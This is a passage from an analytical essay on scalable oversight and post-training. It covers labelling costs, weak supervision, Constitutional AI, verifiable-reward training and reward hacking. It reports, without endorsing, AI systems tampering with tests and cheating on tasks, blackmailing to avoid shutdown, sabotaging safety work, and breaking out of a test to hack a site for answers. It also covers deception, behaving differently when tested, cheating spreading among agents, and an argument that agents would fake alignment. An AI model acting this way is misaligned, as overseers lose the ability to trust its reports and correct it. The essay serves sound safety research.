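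Treating oversight as a problem of cost is close to what "scalable oversight" first meant. Mallen and Belrose (2024) point out in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described scalable oversight in 2016 as a problem of making high-quality supervision cheaper.

Shlegeris wants research to improve the frontier of oversight quality against cost, which is the curve showing the most reliable review a developer can buy for each amount spent per action. A developer can move along the curve by spending more. Critics, debate and similar tools shift the curve itself, so that an hour of an engineer's time catches more flaws. The 2023 survey called the tradeoff between cost and quality fundamental because nobody can eliminate it, but research can still make oversight better at a given cost.

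### What 10,000 hours can buy

Suppose the bank's agent takes 1,000,000 actions a year and the bank can afford 10,000 hours of expert review. Its experts could spend 36 seconds on every action or an hour on each of 10,000 actions chosen at random. Suppose also that 10,000 of the actions contain an obvious error, which an expert would spot within 36 seconds, and 1,000 contain a subtle one, which takes an hour to find.

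| | 36 seconds on every action | One hour on each of 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors caught | 10,000 of 10,000 | About 100 of 10,000 |
| Subtle errors caught | None of 1,000 | About 10 of 1,000 |
| Labels for training | 1,000,000, of which 1,000 are wrong | 10,000, all correct |

If the bank wants to stop bad actions before they take effect, quick reviews work much better against obvious errors, but neither choice helps much against subtle ones. The sample has only a 1% chance of including any particular action, so it offers little protection against an error that would be disastrous the first time it happened. It works better on errors that recur. If the agent makes the same subtle error 300 times, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one instance.

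For training, the choice depends on how many labels the agent needs. The quick labels are 99.9% correct, but every wrong one approves a subtle error, so the agent would learn that subtle errors are acceptable. More quick labels would only reinforce this. The hour-long reviews give the agent about ten correctly labelled examples of a subtle error. If ten are enough, the long reviews are clearly the better choice. If the agent needs 500, the bank would need 500,000 hours of review, fifty times its budget, and might do better to remove only the obvious errors.

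Long reviews work better here because an expert has to read the code before finding anything subtle, and 36 seconds is too short for that. If the chance of finding a flaw were proportional to review time, experts would catch just as many by spreading their hours evenly.

Reviewing work can also take more effort when the work comes from an AI system. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

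Reviews can also arrive too late. Agents may sit idle waiting for approval, and training that updates a model as it works suffers when labels arrive slowly. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, suggests that AI systems about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At that speed, a one-day review would hold up about a month of the agent's work.

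### Few good labels or many cheap ones

Shlegeris thought it was extremely important to find out how many labels very powerful models will need. If larger models learn more from each label, developers might train them on far fewer labels than they use now and spend far more on each.

Mallen and Belrose of EleutherAI studied this tradeoff with partial funding from OpenAI's Superalignment grants. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks and assigned a hypothetical price of $1 to each correct label and 10 cents to each label from a small, unreliable model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

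| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on very small budgets, which covered too few correct labels to teach the model much, while buying only correct labels worked best on large budgets. At $257, 90% of the labels in the best mix were cheap, although roughly half the money went on correct ones. Adding two examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to five points at no extra labelling cost, probably by making the task clearer. The confidence loss that worked well for Burns and colleagues did not help.

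Larger models needed fewer labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 correct labels did not reliably draw out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter model, but they drew out most of it in a 70-billion-parameter model. Ten labels were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92% accuracy. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's training service may have helped in other ways. They also did not test methods for reaching accuracy above 99%, which the bank would want for payment software.

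Krause and Chang (2025) describe a more practical test, from Google's advertising business, in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. They trained two small Gemini models to recognize ads that break company policy, and measured how well the models agreed with experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the model with 3.25 billion parameters, replacing about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert ones raised agreement from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. The model with 1.8 billion parameters gained almost nothing.

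Expertise doesn't fully explain this result. The experts labelled ads that Google had selected because the model had trouble classifying them, and about 40% of those ads broke the policy, compared with 5% in the crowdsourced data. Krause and Chang also found that expert labels reliably beat crowdsourced ones only when agreement among the experts was above 0.8. Experts may not reach that level on harder questions of judgement.

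Using more AI labels can partly make up for their lower quality. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), models trained on 1,497 human labels scored about three points higher than models trained on the same number of AI labels. With 7.6 times as many AI labels, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Choosing the AI labeller and labelling all 11,451 tweets cost less than 70 cents.

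Most of these experiments trained models to sort things into categories. For reinforcement learning, the best evidence comes from mathematics. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the error rate L fell with the number of training problems D approximately as

L = C · D^(−k), where k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

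Here N is the model's size, C depends on the model, and K and N₀ are constants. A higher k means the model gains more from extra problems. This value rises with model size but can never exceed K, and the increases became small beyond 32 billion parameters. Larger models do learn more from each example, as Shlegeris thought they might, but anyone following his strategy of buying fewer and better labels can't count on this improving indefinitely.

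Tan and colleagues could also reuse each problem up to 25 times with little loss. This helps less with human feedback, because a known answer to a mathematics problem can be used to grade any number of new attempts without more human work, while a person's verdict on one action applies only to that action unless a reward model can extend it to others.

The number of labels a model needs also depends on its earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained a Qwen model on eight problems. The model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and its score on a standard test rose by about 30 points. Training on 2,048 problems was no better at the same stage. Llama models needed at least 512 problems to make meaningful progress, and they did worse on mathematics when at least half the labels were wrong. Better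 algorithms may not make up for wrong labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five improved training methods with half the labels wrong, and none beat the standard one.

This is discouraging for the work that worries OpenAI most, because a model doing something truly new would have less relevant background to draw on. It might therefore need more labels on the tasks where each label takes an expert longest.

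The best split also depends on what the labels are for. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, when comparing the accuracy of two classifiers, it is better to collect one noisy label on each of many examples than several labels on each of fewer examples. The bank might therefore want to use slow reviews to train its agent and quick ones to choose between two versions of it, as long as the errors in the quick reviews don't favour one version.

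### Making expert review cheaper

A bank that can't afford more expert hours can choose more carefully which actions its experts review. Suppose an AI screen picks the 10,000 actions for the hour-long reviews, and its selection includes 60% of the subtle errors. The experts then catch 600 of those errors, compared with about 10 when the actions are picked at random.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a screen for AI-written solutions to mathematics problems. One model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller and smaller parts of it. Another judges whether each alleged error is real and serious, and the screen rejects the solution if it confirms even one. The number of solutions an expert has to read for each valid one is

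1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

where p is the share of solutions that are valid, R the share of invalid ones that the screen rejects, and F the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake.

If 2% of solutions are valid and there is no screen, an expert reads an average of 50 to find each valid one. Holding F to 5% means that a screen discards one valid solution in twenty before an expert sees it. At that setting, on research-level problems, having several copies of a model vote rejected 35.9% of invalid solutions, which would reduce the readings per valid solution to 34. The new screen rejected 58.0%, which would reduce them to 23, and extra training raised the rejection rate to 62.3%, which would reduce them to 20. Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond the screen's own ability.

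The screen worked better partly because judging a specific alleged error is easier than judging a whole solution. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the same model scored 0.90 on alleged errors and 0.68 on whole solutions.

Mathematicians can save even more time with programs that check every step of a formal proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that people then mainly have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. That check still requires care. A 2026 audit found hundreds of defects in collections of formal statements, including some statements that were true only because their conditions could never be met.

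### When the overseer is less capable

Cheaper review may not make up for a large gap in ability. In the chess-style ratings of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, an overseer rated G at a particular game beats a system rated H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer that is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one that is 800 points behind wins 1%.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. They expected a model's rating at a game to stay flat until the model can play, then rise with general ability, and level off once more ability no longer helps. Success then depends on which side gains more from becoming more capable.

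In debate, greater capability helped the judge more than the debaters. The models debated 20 questions from each of four datasets over three rounds, and the judge could not see the source text. On three of the datasets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. On the fourth, capability made little difference to either side. In a game about hidden back doors in code, greater capability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, but mainly because the attackers wrote more back doors that worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect.

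The estimated success rates generally fell as the gap in general ability widened. At a gap of 400 points, they were about 50% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, about 10% for back doors and 9.4% for a simulated escape. These figures come from fitted lines and assume the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, so they are not counts of games won. The debate result is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

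The study varied the players' ability but not the overseer's effort. It therefore does not show how much of the gap a longer debate or more careful inspection would close, which is what a developer with a fixed budget most needs to know.

### Telling "too expensive" from "impossible"

Shlegeris concedes that his distinction disappears for actions so subtle that judging one would cost more than the AI project's whole budget. He thinks the distinction will matter in practice because no developer would spend anything close to the whole budget on judging one action.

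Irving partly agreed in a comment on the essay. He endorsed "the quantitative story" and cited his 2023 paper with Brown-Cohen and Piliouras as the purest version of it for debate. But he gave obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can locate the flaw, as an example of what happens when the other difficulties return. Redwood Research has also since turned to a problem that isn't only about cost. In a 2026 essay, it considers handing AI systems open-ended work whose results people can't check effectively, such as making their successors trustworthy.

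A simple curve shows what evidence could separate the two limits. Suppose the share of flaws that experts find in t hours is

c (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ measures how slowly they work and c is the share they could ever find. If τ is 10 hours and c is 100%, they find 9.5% of the flaws in the first hour. If τ is one hour and c is only 15%, they also find 9.5%. After 20 hours they would have found 86% in the first case but still only 15% in the second. Short reviews therefore can't show which limit a laboratory faces. It would have to plant known flaws, or use work that a proof checker can later settle, and see whether more time and help keep improving the experts' verdicts. Shlegeris asked for research of this kind, for example on finding back doors in code.

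### What experts could still check in 2026

Some of the best recent evidence comes from physics, where several studies compared a quick verdict with a slower one. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), specialists re-examined answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. In the three benchmarks built from public exercises, 148 of the 152 apparent errors came from faulty questions, answer keys or automatic graders, and four came from the model. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the specialists removed the flawed questions and corrected the grading.

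The cheap grading had failed badly, but physicists who took their time could work out who was right. The main limit was staffing. On one benchmark, Ansari and colleagues audited only 56 of 70 problems because they didn't have enough people with the right expertise.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) reports a more unsettling case, in which several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were initially marked wrong, but consulting the experts who had written the problems revealed subtle errors in their solutions. The model had been more reliable than its graders on these problems, yet the experts could still recognize this when they looked again.

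In mathematics, experts can still find errors in AI proofs of research problems. The First Proof project released problems that no leading model could solve at the time, and had two or three mathematicians referee each attempt. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 of these proofs, 13 of which the referees had found flawed. Different referees reported some of the same errors, which suggests the errors were real.

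Experts can also overrule an AI critic. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. They rejected the other three because the judge had flagged a missing case that the problem did not require.

Expert approval is weaker evidence than correction. In *QED* (2026), experts accepted all 17 proofs that an AI verifier had passed. Every proof may have been right, or some may have contained errors that neither the verifier nor the experts could recognize. The other counts have the same problem because they include only errors that somebody noticed.

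Often nobody has read the work closely enough to know whether it is correct. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed serious error remaining in the main results of a collection of ten advances, but human reviewers had not independently reconstructed every informal proof. Nie and colleagues report that their screen of OpenAI preprints found mistakes in each of 11 that OpenAI's internal models had missed. These findings may be compatible, because a main result can survive a mistake in its proof. Both are signs of a shortage of careful reading, which the cost argument predicts.

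Disputes that experts could not settle would be better evidence that models had become too capable for experts to evaluate. Suppose two AI systems disagree about many steps in proofs, and specialists study each step for weeks with help from both systems. If the specialists' verdicts matched a proof checker's no more often than chance, the cost of expert review would not explain the failure. None of these studies reports a result like this.

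This test works only where something can eventually establish the right answer. On the fuzzy tasks that Leike's team struggled with, such as judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing, experts often disagree about human work too. A laboratory would have to show that experts disagree more about AI work of the same kind, and that giving them more time does not reduce the disagreement.

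## Whether ordinary post-training can fix problems called fundamental

While some researchers tried to make human review better or cheaper, developers were removing people from much of the training. Constitutional AI replaced human raters with an AI system, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaced them with a program. Both kept the last step of RLHF, reinforcement learning. Developers have used these methods for years and the results are now fairly well documented, so they provide a practical test of the survey's labels.

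### Letting an AI system do the rating

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022 to make models less harmful without asking people to rate harmful answers. The original method had five steps:

1. A model that RLHF had already made helpful answered requests meant to provoke harm, such as a request for an email impersonating a bank.
2. Developers showed the model its answer and a written principle, for example that answers should not help anyone deceive others. The model criticized the answer and rewrote it, sometimes several times with different principles.
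3. Developers trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. The resulting model wrote two answers to each request, and an AI judge estimated which one fitted a principle better.
5. A reward model learned from these estimates, and reinforcement learning continued as in RLHF.

The reward model can learn from the judge's probabilities instead of its choices. If the judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, the loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.8, a gap of 1.39 between the two scores. At 99%, the gap is 4.6. A more confident judge therefore has a stronger influence on the policy, whether or not it is right.

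People kept two jobs. They wrote the principles, and in the original version they still compared answers for helpfulness.

An AI judge mainly reduces the cost of review. It could read the 5,000-line change to the bank's payment software in minutes, fifty times a day. But if it doesn't recognize the double payment, rereading the code won't help, and a policy built from the same underlying model may well have the same blind spot.

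### Letting a program do the grading

In mathematics and programming, developers can often use automatic checks instead of human judgments. A program compares the policy's final answer with a known one, or runs the policy's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

In a common version, the policy attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the failed ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

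Developers relied heavily on this kind of training to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 the company saw its first convincing evidence that it could scale up such models. Around the same time, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, arguing that current alignment techniques would not scale.

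People still choose the problems and write the tests. They judge once, when they decide what counts as success, and a mistake at that point affects every attempt.

### Whether this is still RLHF

The survey calls a problem fundamental if its remedy would no longer be a form of RLHF. The two changes help with some of these problems but not others.

| Problem the survey calls fundamental | With an AI judge | With a program that checks answers |
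|---|---|---|
| People cannot evaluate difficult tasks | The judge may fail too | Solved where a reliable check exists |
| People can be misled | The judge can be misled | Persuasion doesn't work, but gaps in the tests do |
| Cost trades off against quality | Much cheaper labels | Almost free once the check exists |
| One reward cannot represent a diverse society | Whoever writes the principles decides | No help with questions of value |
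| Reward hacking | Remains | Remains |
| Policies can fail in use after correct rewards | Remains | Remains |

Developers worked around people's inability to grade difficult mathematics by removing the human grader. If RLHF strictly requires human feedback, they stopped using RLHF, and the survey was right to label the problem fundamental. But that definition oddly makes Constitutional AI's original training run partly RLHF and partly not, because its reward model learned about harmlessness from an AI judge and about helpfulness from people. On a looser definition, RLHF covers any reinforcement learning from judgements of a model's outputs, and cheaper AI ratings are an improvement within it. The engineering is the same under both definitions, so readers can infer little from the label about how hard the problem was to fix.

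OpenAI's own argument was about "current techniques", which is more relevant to what a laboratory should fund. Training on checkable answers got around weak raters with techniques close to the current ones, but only for tasks where somebody can write an automatic check. No program can decide whether an idea for alignment research is worth pursuing, and Leike's team reported little progress on fuzzy tasks of this sort.

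The table's last two rows provide a different kind of evidence against the labels. If reward hacking were a limitation of human feedback, it should have become rarer when training stopped using human feedback.

### Why cheating survived

The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty helps explain why it didn't. A reward of 1 instead of 0 multiplies an answer's relative likelihood by e^(1/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and a program rewards any code that passes its tests. Suppose also that the starting model tampers with the tests in one attempt out of 1,000, and that tampering always earns the reward.

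| Honest attempts that pass before training | Share of answers that tamper after training |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9% |
| None | 96% |

Training strengthens both honest work and cheating when they pass, so cheating stays rare if honest work often passes, but only cheating is strengthened if honest work never does. Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy in this calculation, and it reinforces whichever successful answers happen to turn up. Still, the calculation suggests that reward hacking should be worst on the hardest tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks are consistent with that.

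*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested four kinds of loophole, including tampering with the reward and letting a model evaluate itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Reward hacking is more than a nuisance, because Anthropic's 2025 study found that cheating on coding tasks led to misbehaviour elsewhere. The researchers first gave a model factual information about ways to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating worked. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the model began trying to sabotage safety work, among other things, at about the same point in training as it learned to cheat.

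The study also found a simple remedy, a form of "inoculation prompting". Developers tell the model to misbehave during training, and it later misbehaves less when it isn't told to. A plausible explanation is that a model given permission to cheat doesn't learn to be a rule-breaker. This is an ordinary change to post-training and involves no superhuman supervision. But developers have to know which misbehaviour to inoculate against, and here they knew because they had built the experiment around it.

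Rewarding good behaviour directly also depends on what developers think to cover. Pachocki describes it as very effective in the average case but brittle, because it relies on the situations covered in training and on the model's ability to generalize from them. His example is a July 2026 incident in which, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Pachocki notes that the agents respected one boundary, against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned.

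### Leike's case for simple fixes

Before he became more optimistic, Leike worried about heavy reinforcement learning, and in early 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations and o3 "lies a lot". Most of these early models would also blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 set a record for deception, though Anthropic removed most of the deception before release.

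By January 2026 he thought the memo had aged badly. His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI system receives a scenario, such as an assistant on an illegal marketplace, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A second AI then scores the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

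Anthropic used simple fixes for "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent takes harmful actions such as blackmail on its own initiative. It added some examples of good behaviour, reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and, according to Leike, had stayed there.

That zero may partly reflect recognition of the test, since Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time once researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Leike responds that Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 especially alert to tests, and that the finished model was both less alert and less misaligned. He therefore thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. This is decent evidence for Opus 4.5, but he doesn't extend his conclusion to other companies' models.

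A model that never misbehaves in known scenarios may still fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the research that first reported the blackmail, documents frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Developers can probably train these behaviours away too, now that somebody has described them, but nobody knows how many others remain undescribed.

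Leike limits the argument to models whose work people can read. Once people no longer understand what a model does, he expects alignment training to feel like improving a score on a test that the developers can't look at and don't fully trust. He adds that making an equally capable but malicious Claude would also be pretty easy.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, had argued two months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that success with current models is weak evidence about the difficult cases. He agrees with Leike about current models, most of which he considers pretty well aligned, and he would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect.

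Hubinger thinks nobody has yet had to oversee a system that does things too complex for people to understand. AI assistance can help with long transcripts because there is so much to read, but people can still judge what is in them. As long as people can establish what happened, they can find a fault, change the training and check again. Hubinger thinks this loop explains much of the success so far, and that it fails when people can't establish what happened.

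A model must also behave well for the right reasons, so that it keeps behaving well where nobody can check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case where this failed. Researchers rewarded an AI agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It scored perfectly in training, but no longer did once the coin was moved.

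Developers have already met this problem in language models, where learning to reward hack has led to other kinds of misbehaviour. Hubinger calls these cases the easy version, in which misaligned models wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words and behaved badly in obviously artificial scenarios. He expects more capable models to hide their misalignment better. He also suggests that current models imitate the crude villainous machines of fiction, while a smarter model could imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave.

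His largest worry is about training on long tasks, such as running a company. The argument has four steps:

1. Such tasks are commercially valuable, and they reward gathering money, influence and other resources.
2. Enough training on them produces an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Most agents with long-term goals would benefit from pretending to be aligned, because it keeps developers from changing those goals.
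4. An agent that pretends well gets the same rewards as an aligned one, so training on results no longer corrects its goals.

In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from training on long real-world tasks at 20–25%. He estimated 10–15% for reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned character, and 5–10% for misalignment from learning to predict text alone. He has since lowered the text-prediction estimate to 1–5%, because larger models trained only on prediction have not become agents with their own goals. He did not lower the estimate for long real-world tasks, because developers had done little of that training by late 2025.

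The second and third steps seem the most open to doubt. A model could learn to run a business well within limits it accepts, as people do, and it need not care about preserving its goals. But the fourth step doesn't depend on how smart the raters are. Human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks would all reward a model that pretended perfectly to be aligned. This is a reason to look inside models, or to test training methods on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned.

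Leike and Hubinger disagree mainly about timing. Both want to build an automated alignment researcher to work on the hardest problems. Leike expects people to be able to understand and align it with improved versions of current methods. Hubinger warns that aligning it may require solving some of the hard problems first, and that there may be too little time to leave them all until it is built.

### Rewarding good behaviour on purpose

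In June 2026 OpenAI published one of the more careful tests of how far ordinary training generalizes. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write conversations, each calling for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of 12 fields, such as medicine or law. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asks for a plan to make the status lights on 620 warehouse robots look brighter within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids a risky software update to the whole fleet.

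OpenAI's "beneficial trait" training and Anthropic's constitutional method both base the reward on a written account of good behaviour instead of on which answer a person preferred. This makes them quite alike with respect to human raters, although The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* calls them fundamentally different.

Only 5% of the reinforcement-learning data was for training the traits. A comparison model had the same starting point and the same amount of computing power but was trained only on the standard data. The trait-trained model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations made for other purposes, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three, in the statistical sense.

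The study is persuasive because its controls indicate that the reward, rather than the subject matter of the conversations, produced the improvement. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. When they kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant gains on the ten evaluations they checked.

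The trait-trained model became more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. Refusals don't account for the whole gain, because it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations among questions that both models answered.

The gains also did not remove the underlying problems. On coding tasks with no honest solution, the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400 with the health conversations, a big improvement but still a poor result. The average gain was only 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used real conversations with users, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Ordinary conversations may leave less room for improvement, or the model may have behaved somewhat better when it recognized a test.

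This is good evidence against the pessimistic view that every post-training fix is narrow and developers have to patch faults one at a time. It is also relevant to Leike's old puzzle about why some behaviours generalize and others don't. But every evaluation depended on a grader who could recognize a good answer. If a superhuman model's answer were harmful in a way no grader could recognize, it would pass this kind of evaluation.

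### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with automated researchers was about weak supervision. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave similar agents the more practical job of training ten common faults out of small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

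Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, so most methods used the small model's own outputs. On each benchmark, or standard test, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

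(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

They took the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks per fault. A method that achieved 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.43 instead of the ordinary average of 0.63, and one that achieved nothing on even one benchmark would score zero. This made it hard to win by exploiting one test. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalize well.

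According to Anthropic, with several benchmarks the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. In all ten cases, the leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research proposed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the ten faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

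The headline figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for the people, overstate the difference. The 20% is the average for six researchers, and Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The people also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of three points, the top scorer would appear about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

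The fixes also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could only detect large losses.

In the trial most relevant to the laboratories' plans, a slightly weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through the full process, closed 72% of it. Sonnet's method had an advantage in this comparison because it optimized for the same kind of audit that produced the score. The two models are also close in ability, so the trial provides little evidence about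 whether a much weaker model could align a stronger one.

It is fair to conclude that cheap, ordinary training can fix many known faults, and that finding the right training no longer takes much human time. But the approach needs a trustworthy measure of each fault, which people supplied. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 answers themselves. That step would fail for a model whose answers they could not understand, and the agents would then very efficiently improve a number that might mean nothing. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about automated research concerns such cases, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to them.

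### Cheating in 2026

Independent tests suggest that developers can greatly reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using.

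| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The rate of cheating varies almost eightyfold between models released by major companies, so it must depend a lot on how they are built and trained. The two Google models alone differ by a factor of nearly eight. The survey's label "fundamental" is still right in the narrow sense that nobody has reached zero, but a customer choosing between these models would care much more about the difference in rates. The rates cover only cheating that Gray Swan knew how to recognize, and they don't show whether the best models are more honest or partly better at noticing tests.

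Results are worse under harder conditions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute analysed how models behaved in its cybersecurity tests. It defined cheating as leaving the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five frontier models cheated, though the institute had not prompted any of them to. When questioned later, the models acknowledged in fewer than half of cases that their cheating was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

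Cheating rates for single agents may also understate the problem for groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

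Training that makes one agent reliable may not be enough for a hundred agents that share a workspace. If each of 100 agents had a 0.8% chance of cheating on its first task, the chance that at least one would cheat is about 55%. Whether the others would copy it depends on the model and on what they can see of one another's work, and nobody has shown that Vaid's rates apply to the most honest models in Gray Swan's table.

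The most serious incident happened during a UK institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 had access to the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the model took a series of unauthorized actions and was deliberately run without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes deceptive behaviour towards a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

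Post-training had evidently taught the model to give the right answer but not to act on it reliably. A rater who judged only its opinions would have found little wrong. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which supports Leike's view that developers can reduce faults once they find them. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

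People could recognize and reproduce this misbehaviour, so it belongs to what Hubinger calls the easy version of the problem. It shows that ordinary training can leave dangerous behaviour in a leading model well before human judgement reaches its limit. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to remove training environments that encourage such behaviour and is expanding its alignment training, but it still calls the matter "unsettled science".

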